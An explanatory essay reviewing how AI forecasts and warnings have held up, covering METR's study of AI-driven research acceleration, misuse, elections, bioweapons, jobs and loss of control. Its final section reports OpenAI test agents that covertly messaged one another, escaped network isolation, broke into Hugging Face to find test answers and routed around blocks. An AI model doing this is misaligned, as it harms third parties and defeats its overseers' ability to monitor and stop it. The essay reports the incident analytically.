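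### What METR measured and what it guessed

The November finding comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They held about 15 interviews, examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

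The main measurement is how fast Anthropic's models have improved on an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With every developer's models included, the figure is 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

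The shape of the curve is also open to argument. Much of the rise came with one unusually capable model, Claude Mythos. Earlier in the year, Todd had pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might simply have caught up with its rivals, or spent an unusual amount of computing power on that model. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models does not explain the acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader who redrew METR's graph found that it fits quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, which is still an acceleration, though a milder one.

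METR guessed that AI caused "perhaps" 80 percent of the current speed-up, and thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. The table shows how much the result depends on this guess and on the figure used for the total speed-up. It treats AI's share as a share of the added speed, so if the total speed-up is 1.9 times, AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, which gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times.

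| Total speed-up | AI's share of it | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (Anthropic's models) | 80% | 1.7 |
| 1.9 | 50% | 1.45 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 80% | 1.3 |
| 1.4 | 50% | 1.2 |
| 3 (METR's high case) | 80% | 2.6 |

The lower figures would have surprised few people. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

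Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent. To keep information from competitors, Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, and the redacted parts include METR's reasons for crediting AI. METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. METR was still in a much better position than the Bureau of Mines, which let General Motors control the results of its study of leaded petrol. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and tell readers whether they depended on redacted material.

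The redactions matter most when a verdict depends on a threshold. Anthropic's safety policy includes a warning level at which AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought that they might already have crossed the threshold. The measurements are too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so "below two" and "about two" were both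 defensible, but they left readers with very different impressions.

### Can researchers really be working ten times faster?

If AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that, as Cotra (2026) explains step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and researchers find better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of improvement. Finding methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so making methods improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Good ideas also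 get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about 12 times faster, and Cotra takes the similarity of the two figures as support.

An economist would test the claim that AI makes researchers much more productive by asking whether anybody would act as if it were true. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, does this with a similar model from Greenblatt, in which progress in methods is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI makes labour seven times more effective, progress is 7^0.55, or about 2.9 times, faster. Losing AI would then slow progress as much as losing 91 percent of the computing power for experiments, which would reduce compute^0.45 by the same factor of 2.9. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would give up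 that much computing power to keep AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers, the median answer was that they would give up 30 percent of their team's computing power to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. In the same model, that implies that the latest AI makes labour only about 1.3 times more effective than GPT-5.2 does.

This is a good reason to distrust the figure of 12. METR (2026) had warned in May, in a review of an earlier Anthropic report, that the company's staff survey was weak evidence, partly because people struggle to answer such questions accurately. But OpenAI's question compared new models with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so AI's total contribution should be larger than 1.3. Tadepalli accepts that the true figure is probably higher than the survey implies, though not by nearly enough to reach seven.

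The other difficulty is that METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, but not computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company will buy more computing power for experiments when its researchers become more productive, and that counting this extra power reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below 50 percent.

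The answer depends partly on what would have happened without AI. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, both gains could be credited to AI. But chips cost money and take time to build, while software can improve much faster. Tadepalli's way of dividing the credit is therefore more informative about whether AI can keep speeding itself up. AI is probably responsible for a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, but 1.7 looks more like a high estimate than a central one.

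### How other forecasters did

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published an earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which described the coming years one at a time. According to AI 2027, it correctly predicted that models would reason step by step in words, that companies would use more computing power when running models to get better answers, that the United States would restrict exports of AI chips, and that a single training run would cost $100 million. These predictions are impressive for 2021, but Kokotajlo and his AI 2027 co-authors chose which successes to list, and they say he got many other things wrong, so the list can't provide a success rate.

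A survey of forecasts for 2025 gives a fairer test because the organisers fixed the questions in advance and scored every answer they could. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed forecasts from 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI. Half of them expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
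|---|---|---|
| Research engineering tasks (RE-Bench; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Real programming problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

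People who expected rapid progress were about right on benchmarks, but they greatly underestimated revenue and greatly overestimated public concern. Respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted benchmark results about as well as those who expected it sooner. Accurate forecasts for 2025 therefore do little to show which group is right about 2030, like the early signs to which both sides gave the same probability.

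Some sceptics did much worse. Dan Luu, who had graded the futurists harshly, also checked Ed Zitron, the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu had come across. *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* found Zitron wrong on "roughly everything", including repeated claims that language models had stopped improving. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that none of the big technology companies knew how to grow any more. In 2025 revenue grew by 22 percent at Meta, 17 percent at Microsoft and 15 percent at Google's parent company. Zitron also wrote that Google's goal of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should be fired. Gemini had 750 million users by the end of the year.

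Luu built the sample by asking ChatGPT for a list of predictions, without telling it to favour right or wrong ones. Luu then read the posts and removed predictions that couldn't turn out false. One of these was that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, which a Reddit user had counted as a failed forecast of collapse.

Zitron's record refutes the claim that AI would stand still. It doesn't refute sceptics who expected benchmarks to keep rising but still think human-level AI is decades away. It also can't vindicate AI 2027, because AI 2027 could be wrong too.

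### Fast progress, automated research and an intelligence explosion

People who argue about AI 2027 often treat three claims as one: that AI will improve quickly, that it will automate AI research, and that this will set off an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement brings the next one sooner. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The forecast of fast progress has been right. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April, and attributed it to models that reason at length before they answer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in late November that the abilities most useful for AI research were still improving rapidly and had become harder to measure. Luu describes spending minutes to get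 AI to write a new text search engine, which would probably have cost over a million dollars before language models. The exact pace AI 2027 predicted was somewhat too fast, according to its latest combined grade, but it was much closer than the people who declared it refuted in 2025.

AI research is only partly automated. AI already speeds up the work considerably at Anthropic, but as of December 2026 no company can do without its human researchers. Lifland and colleagues call the point when a company can do so a Superhuman AI Researcher, and all of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. As recently as August, Kokotajlo gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of several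 specific bottlenecks.

An intelligence explosion requires each doubling of AI's abilities to take less time than the one before, which automating research does not guarantee. Suppose AI does all the research and the first doubling takes 12 months. If each further doubling takes 80 percent as long as the one before, the second takes 9.6 months, the third 7.7, and any number of doublings fits within 60 months. If each takes 20 percent longer than the last, because good ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, progress slows even though no human is involved.

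In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers what METR's findings imply about this feedback loop when computing power stays fixed. More capable models seem to add much more research labour than Davidson had thought. It is less clear whether extra labour keeps producing results without more computing power for experiments, and Davidson changed that estimate only slightly. Davidson thinks an explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way".

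Tadepalli points to a different obstacle. An AI that is superhuman at AI research might still not outperform the best experts in medicine or law, because it would need data from those fields that research inside an AI company doesn't supply. METR studied only AI research, so its findings shouldn't change the mind of anyone who expects progress to stall in other fields. Google DeepMind's recent return to the front of the field also counts somewhat against the idea that the company with the best internal models will keep increasing its lead. Sacks made much the same observation in 2025, and it has held up better than the conclusion he drew from it. Commentators who took METR's study as proof that AI is dangerous also concluded too much, in the opposite direction, since how fast AI improves is a separate question from what it will do.

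The new forecasts are bolder than the scenario was, so they can be tested sooner. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that before 2028 AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. If that hasn't happened by the end of 2027, the evidence will favour a sceptic who gave it a 1 percent chance over someone who gave it 50 percent by about 2 to 1. If it has happened, the evidence will favour the other forecaster by 50 to 1. Neither ratio applies if companies or governments slow development down before then, because the forecasts are conditional on no such slowdown.

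## What became of early warnings about misuse of AI and lost jobs?

A model can improve quickly without causing any of the harm people warned about. A warning may concern what a system can do, what people will do with it, or how it will affect society. Tests can show what a system can do, but misuse is known only when someone detects it. The effect on society is the hardest to establish, because it requires estimating what would have happened without the system. People often answer a warning of one kind with evidence about another, which explains much of the confusion over GPT-2, election fakes, biological weapons and jobs.

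### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a page or so of coherent prose, but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use such models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It listed misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). The warning was about the use of language models in general, and it gave no date or probability. OpenAI also said of its decision to withhold the full version, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

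Many researchers thought the decision was silly. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, summed up the reaction among academics who study language as saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to get publicity. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could also spread fake news and asked whether we should stop making babies, as quoted by The Next Web. Howard disagreed with the critics. He was sure people would use the technology maliciously, and estimated that copying the model would cost about $100,000, which a foreign government could easily afford.

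OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. It looked for misuse over those nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that people on public forums had discussed misusing GPT-2, but that the team found nobody directly misusing it. Those who discussed it showed little technical understanding, and the team thought media attention had given them the idea. The team also warned that it was unlikely to detect misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals.

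GPT-2 could do some of what OpenAI feared. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute adapted it to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI reported that people in a Cornell University survey rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, only slightly higher than the 6.72 they gave the next largest version. Still, few people seem to have wanted to use the model in these ways.

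OpenAI's caution is probably not the reason the feared wave of abuse did not come. Students at Brown University published a similar model while OpenAI was still holding its own back, and after November anybody could download the original. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, notes that by then it cost around $20 to train a model of that class from scratch, a five-thousandth of Howard's estimate. If GPT-2 had been dangerous, we would probably have noticed by then.

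People did misuse later models in the ways OpenAI had described. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) describes a study that found AI now writes more than 51 percent of spam. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) tested phishing emails on 101 participants. Fully automated emails and emails by human experts each got 54 percent of recipients to click, compared with 12 percent in a control group. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) says OpenAI reported in October 2026 that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 false news stories, some of which real outlets published.

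These findings show less about the amount of harm. Spammers may be sending the same number of messages as before and just writing them differently. Heiding and colleagues had about 25 people in each of their four groups, so the figure of 54 percent could easily be off by 20 points. Their study can show that the automated emails worked much better than the control emails, but not that they worked as well as the experts' emails.

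OpenAI's warning was therefore right about language models in general, though some years early. It was wrong if we read it as a warning about GPT-2, and LeCun's joke still looks fair as a comment on that model, because the later evidence came from others. Jack Clark, who handled the announcement for OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, reached a similar view. In the essay that Willison quotes, he writes that well-founded forecasts of AI risks do eventually come true, but that people have predicted poorly when they will, at what scale and how severely.

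The argument returned in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* points out that Anthropic had much better evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. In a test with flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous model produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Outside the company, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, had also noticed a change. He said that "the world switched" and AI-written reports of security flaws were no longer obviously wrong.

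Anthropic put its first Mythos-class model on public sale on 9 June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, saw this as a repeat of OpenAI's 2019 routine with GPT-2. But Anthropic had said in April that it planned to release such models once it had built safeguards, so the release doesn't show that the danger was invented. Two months may not have been long enough to build good safeguards, but that is a separate question. Mythos also doesn't vindicate OpenAI's caution about GPT-2, since finding flaws in software has little to do with writing fake news.

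### Elections

According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), 2024 was supposed to be the "first AI election". Experts warned that AI could flood voters with fabricated evidence of fraud and with deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos of people). In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. That month, New Hampshire voters got phone calls in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary.

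The warnings combined a claim about use (campaigns and foreign governments would make many fakes) with a claim about the total effect (the fakes would mislead enough people to damage elections). After the vote, the general view was that neither had come true. Meta said AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 known election deepfakes from around the world. They found that half were not meant to deceive anyone, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

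This is good evidence against a flood in 2024, even though Meta has an interest in the answer and counts only what its fact-checkers see. It is weaker evidence about the effect on voters, which neither Meta nor Kapoor and Narayanan measured.

In December 2025 two teams published large experiments on another danger, that chatbots could sway voters. In the Nature study, Hause Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shifts were about 10 points. In the Science study, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Models were most persuasive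 when they made many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

The alarm about 2024 was mostly about fake images and recordings, so these experiments on conversation do little to vindicate it, although some commentators thought they did. The experiments are also evidence of what a chatbot can do when researchers pay people to talk to it, much as the feed experiments showed what a redesigned feed could do. Outside such experiments, very few voters have long political arguments with a chatbot designed to change their minds.

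*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8 percent of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Suppose that these users also made up 8 percent of voters, that the chatbots all campaigned for the same party, and that 4 in 100 of these users switched to it from the other party. Then 0.32 percent of voters would have switched, moving the gap between the parties by 0.64 points. That could decide a very close race, but the assumptions are extreme. In the conversations that Jonathan Nagler of New York University analysed, people asked for facts, such as the date of the election, far more often than for advice on how to vote.

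The 8 percent may be too low because many people get AI answers without going to a chatbot. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports a survey in which about two in five voters had received election details from an AI summary in a search engine. Bode and Groome describe an audit in which AI answers to most questions about when, where and how to vote were correct 92 to 95 percent of the time, and were less accurate in Spanish than in English.

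The flood of fakes arrived in 2026, at least in political advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political ads, had found 33 that used AI by May. By early September it had found 164, with just under $80 million spent on them (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). Spending reached $187 million by the end of the campaign, more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 cycle, and 90 percent of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

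The count includes ads that campaigns only touched up with AI, so not all of that money paid for deepfakes. Because the researchers found the ads partly through news reports and AI disclaimers, they missed some. They may have found more in 2026 because more people were looking, but that can't explain a three-thousandfold rise.

Some of the fakes were blatant. PolitiFact describes an ad in which a lifelike fake of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, appears to call Jesus "a radical feminist". Talarico was one of the candidates deepfakes targeted most, and he won. Republicans lost heavily across the country, and Javaid (2026) reported on the ads under the title *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*.

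The results do not fully support that verdict. Without the fakes, Talarico might have won by more, or by less if they annoyed voters. A party that expects to lose may also spend more on attacks, which would make the attacks look useless even if they helped. To measure the effect, researchers would have to show the ads to some randomly chosen voters and not to others. The results do show that AI ads did not give the Republicans an advantage large enough to overcome everything else going against them.

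The claim that people would flood campaigns with AI fakes was wrong about 2024 and right about 2026. Better video models made the change possible, and campaigns also became more willing to use them. There is no good evidence that fakes decided elections in either year. It was correct to say in December 2024 that the flood had not happened, but wrong to predict that it never would.

### Biological weapons

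In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned a US Senate subcommittee that in two to three years AI systems might be able to "fill in all the missing pieces" that people without expertise would need for a large-scale biological attack, unless developers put suitable safeguards in place. This was precise for a public warning, because Amodei specified what a system could do, when (July 2025 to July 2026) and under what condition, and called the risk substantial rather than certain.

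The first trials found little evidence that access to a language model helped. In January 2024 the research organisation RAND reported on small teams that spent up to seven weeks planning a fictional attack, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well. Experts who scored the plans found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in how workable their plans were. The same month OpenAI published a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy scores by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

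Sceptics cited these trials as evidence that the fear was exaggerated. The trials were good evidence against the claim that the models of 2023 were already dangerous. But Amodei had said that those models could not yet do it. Believers and sceptics should therefore both have expected roughly these results, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1 to 1.

Newer models did much better on written tasks. In April 2025 the nonprofit SecureBio and its partners published a test of practical problems in virology. Expert virologists correctly answered 22 percent of the questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 percent. A month later Anthropic reported a small trial in which people had up to two days to draft a plan. Those who used its new model, Claude Opus 4, scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet.

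Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used before, including filters that block dangerous answers about biology and tighter security against theft of the model. In July OpenAI took similar steps with ChatGPT Agent. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that its model could help a novice build a weapon, and OpenAI called its decision precautionary, but neither company said that its model definitely could. The safeguards show that the companies had become more worried, but they are not independent evidence of the danger.

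In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site tested whether better answers on paper would let beginners do the physical work. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models, and gave them eight weeks to attempt harmless tasks in a real laboratory. Of the people with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it.

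Those percentages correspond to four people in one group and five in the other, so they are only weak evidence that AI didn't help. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range of 0.74 to 2.62. So the models of mid-2025 may have made no difference, or may have more than doubled a beginner's chances on such a task, but they did not turn beginners into experts.

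A different trial tested novices on biology problems they could solve at a computer and found a much larger benefit. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. The two results are compatible because AI gives novices good answers, but written answers can't prevent some of the mistakes made by people who have never worked in a laboratory.

The evidence so far shows that Amodei was right that models would soon have much of the missing knowledge, but not yet that they would supply every missing piece. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, near the start of the period Amodei named, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable. If this verdict changes, it too will probably change because of a newer model rather than a reexamination of the old trials.

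Nobody has carried out a mass-casualty biological attack with the help of AI, but this is weak evidence for or against the warnings. Few people want to commit such an attack, so several years without one were likely even if the models could help. The safeguards may have stopped someone, in which case the warnings helped prevent an attack, but the companies would need to show that they blocked a serious attempt before claiming much credit.

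### Radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it obvious that AI would be better than radiologists at reading scans within five years, though he added that it might take ten. His prediction was about what AI could do by 2021, or 2026 at the latest, but his advice made sense only if the jobs would disappear as well.

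Radiologists' jobs did not disappear. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress in September 2025 that American hospitals had offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year. Radiologists' average pay was about $520,000, 48 percent more than in 2015. The New York Times had reported in May that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55 percent more radiologists than when Hinton spoke.

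Mousa gives several reasons. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time reading images and the rest on work such as talking to patients and other doctors. Regulators and insurers have been reluctant to let software work alone. And when scans become faster to read, hospitals may order more of them, much as banks opened more branches after cash machines arrived.

Hinton told the New York Times that he had been speaking only of image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This is partly fair for the claim about reading scans. In January 2020, well within the five years, a Google team reported in Nature that its system had outperformed six radiologists at finding breast cancer in mammograms. But radiologists read many kinds of scan for many diseases. In a test of 50 difficult cases in autumn 2025, qualified radiologists got 83 percent right, trainees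 45 percent and GPT-5 30 percent. Within about two months a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, had scored 51 percent, higher than the trainees. The gap with qualified radiologists has probably narrowed further since.

Hinton's advice to "stop training radiologists now" has held up worse than his forecast. An American who entered medical school in 2016 and then specialised in radiology would have qualified around 2025, during a shortage. If hospitals had followed the advice, patients would now wait longer for their scans. Even if AI eventually takes over most of the work, the advice will have come at least a decade too early.

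### Entry-level and white-collar jobs

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. This warning was about the total effect on society, unlike his warning about biology. The five years end in May 2030.

The most striking evidence for it came that August. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to follow millions of workers. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. In a later version of the paper, the fall was 16 percent.

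Rising interest rates were a rival explanation, because they hit technology companies hard in 2022. The Stanford team partly addressed this by comparing young workers in more and less exposed jobs within the same company, so that a company's general troubles would affect both groups. The difference remained, even when they left out technology companies. But companies that had hired too many young programmers during the pandemic might have cut back on those jobs anyway. Critics also noted that hiring for some of these jobs began to weaken before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and AI can't have caused that early decline.

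Other researchers found almost no effect on jobs. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale reported that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet spread, and that part of the change had begun before ChatGPT. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records. They could rule out an average effect of more than about 2 percent on the pay or hours of people who used chatbots, though their records ended in 2024.

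The American findings may not conflict. Suppose that 2 million of 160 million workers are young and in the most exposed jobs, and that AI eliminates 16 percent of those jobs. Losing those 320,000 jobs would be serious for people who have just left university, but they are only 0.2 percent of all employment, so the loss would be hard to detect in a study of the whole economy. The loss might also not appear in the Danish study, because it followed people who had jobs, and a company that stops hiring beginners doesn't change the pay of its existing staff.

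In March 2026 economists at Anthropic published results that fit this explanation. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI. They did find some sign that the rate at which young people started new jobs in those occupations had fallen, by about 14 percent, though this result was only just statistically significant. Anthropic has an interest in how people see AI's effect on jobs, but these modest findings do little to support its chief executive's forecast.

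The best evidence for lost jobs is narrow, and it concerns slower hiring of young people rather than mass layoffs. We should expect to see this early on if Amodei is right, but also if AI makes it harder to start a career in a few occupations and has little effect elsewhere, so it barely helps us choose between the two views. American unemployment is still far below 10 percent, which is evidence against a forecast of the full effect within a year or so, but only weak evidence against one that runs to 2030. The studies also cover only the models available from 2022 to early 2026. An employer who could not replace a junior analyst with one of those may be able to with a newer one, just as the spammers who had no use for GPT-2 found a use for its successors.

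## Do AI systems that act against instructions vindicate the warnings about loss of control?

Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Within a decade, Norbert Wiener warned that people would be unable to stop intelligent machines from pursuing their own objectives. For most of the time since, nobody could test these warnings because machines could do little that their programmers had not planned. Then in July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's computers, although nobody had told them to.

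### Four claims in one warning

The modern form of the warning comes largely from three writers. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a robot built only to play chess. He argued that unless its makers are very careful, it will resist being switched off, break into other machines and gather resources, because all of these help it win more games. Almost any goal would give a system the same reasons to do these things.

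The philosopher Nick Bostrom added in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine can be extremely intelligent and still have a goal that people would find worthless or horrible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warned in 2008 that training may not give a machine the goal its designers intend. For example, a machine rewarded for making people smile might end up filling the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces.

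Together these arguments make four claims, and different evidence bears on each.

| Claim | What we should see if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained systems acquire goals nobody intended | Behaviour that developers did not want, in situations unlike those in training | Systems do what developers meant even in unfamiliar situations |
| Capable systems work around restrictions | Systems that meet an obstacle find a way past it | Systems stop and report the obstacle |
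| The problem grows with capability | Violations become more frequent or more harmful in better models, despite efforts to prevent them | Violations become rarer and milder, even when models don't suspect a test |
| It ends in disaster | Systems hide what they do, resist correction and keep gaining power | People keep detecting and stopping violations, even by systems that surpass them |

A person can accept the claim about restrictions and reject the one about disaster. Most of the argument over whether the warning has come true is between people thinking of different rows of this table.

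### Knowing and caring

An earlier dispute concerned the claim about unintended goals. In October 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett published *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* on the forum LessWrong. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* criticized a group of writers at MIRI, mainly Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger. On Barnett's reading, they had thought it would be very hard to specify human values well enough for a machine to act on them.

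By 2023 anybody could describe a situation to GPT-4 and get a judgement of how good or bad it was, about as sensible as an ordinary person's. Developers could then use those judgements to score another system's actions. Barnett argued that humans had therefore obtained a usable description of their values before anybody had built a superintelligent machine. Barnett concluded that something MIRI had treated as a major obstacle had turned out to be fairly easy, and that MIRI's writers should have become more optimistic. Barnett did not say that the whole problem was solved, or accuse MIRI of predicting that a superintelligent machine would misunderstand people.

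Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger replied that the hard part had always been to make a system care about human values, not understand them. Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI had always been talking about getting something into an AI's preferences, as distinct from its picture of the world.

Several old texts support them. Bensinger titled a 2013 post *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. Bostrom described a machine with the goal of making people happy, which puts electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains. He wrote that the machine may understand that its programmers meant something else, but its goal is "to make us happy, not to do what the programmers meant". Soares made the same point in a 2015 paper on teaching values to machines. These texts all appeared years before any language model could discuss ethics, so the group did not invent the distinction between knowing what people meant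 and caring about it to rescue a failed prediction.

Other texts support Barnett. In talks from 2016 and 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares both used the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. The broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. A score that matched Mickey's real preferences would also subtract 10 points for a flooded workshop, 1,000 for a dead person, and so on through a very long list. Soares presented the items missing from the broom's score as the first difficulty. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes a wishing machine that gets somebody's mother out of a burning building by blowing the building up. A reader of these texts could reasonably have concluded that writing the list was a large part of the problem, and GPT-4 could have written most of that list.

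So Barnett was right that one difficulty had shrunk, but the others' main argument did not depend on it. The improvement may also matter less than it seems, because a judge that does well on ordinary situations may fail when a powerful system searches for actions that the judge will overrate. We can't infer how often that would happen from GPT-4's good sense about ordinary situations.

Neither side's texts said how much a system trained on human writing would come to care. Evidence on that question came later, from experiments and accidents.

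### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had tried to cut the test computers off from the internet, and it ran the models without some of the safeguards used in its products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents meant to work separately found a way to leave messages for one another. They got online, and some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained some private data. They were mostly looking for answers to the test. Other agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this.

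The company's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, more than a week after the agents began using Hugging Face accounts that were not theirs. One team had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the people handling a related security problem in early July didn't understand what it meant. They blocked the routes they knew about, and agents found others within days.

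OpenAI calls the episode a "warning shot". People could still stop the agents once they understood what was happening, so it was not a full loss of control. But the only reason they hadn't stopped them earlier was that they hadn't noticed, and until people notice what a system is doing, it can act as freely as if they were unable to stop it.

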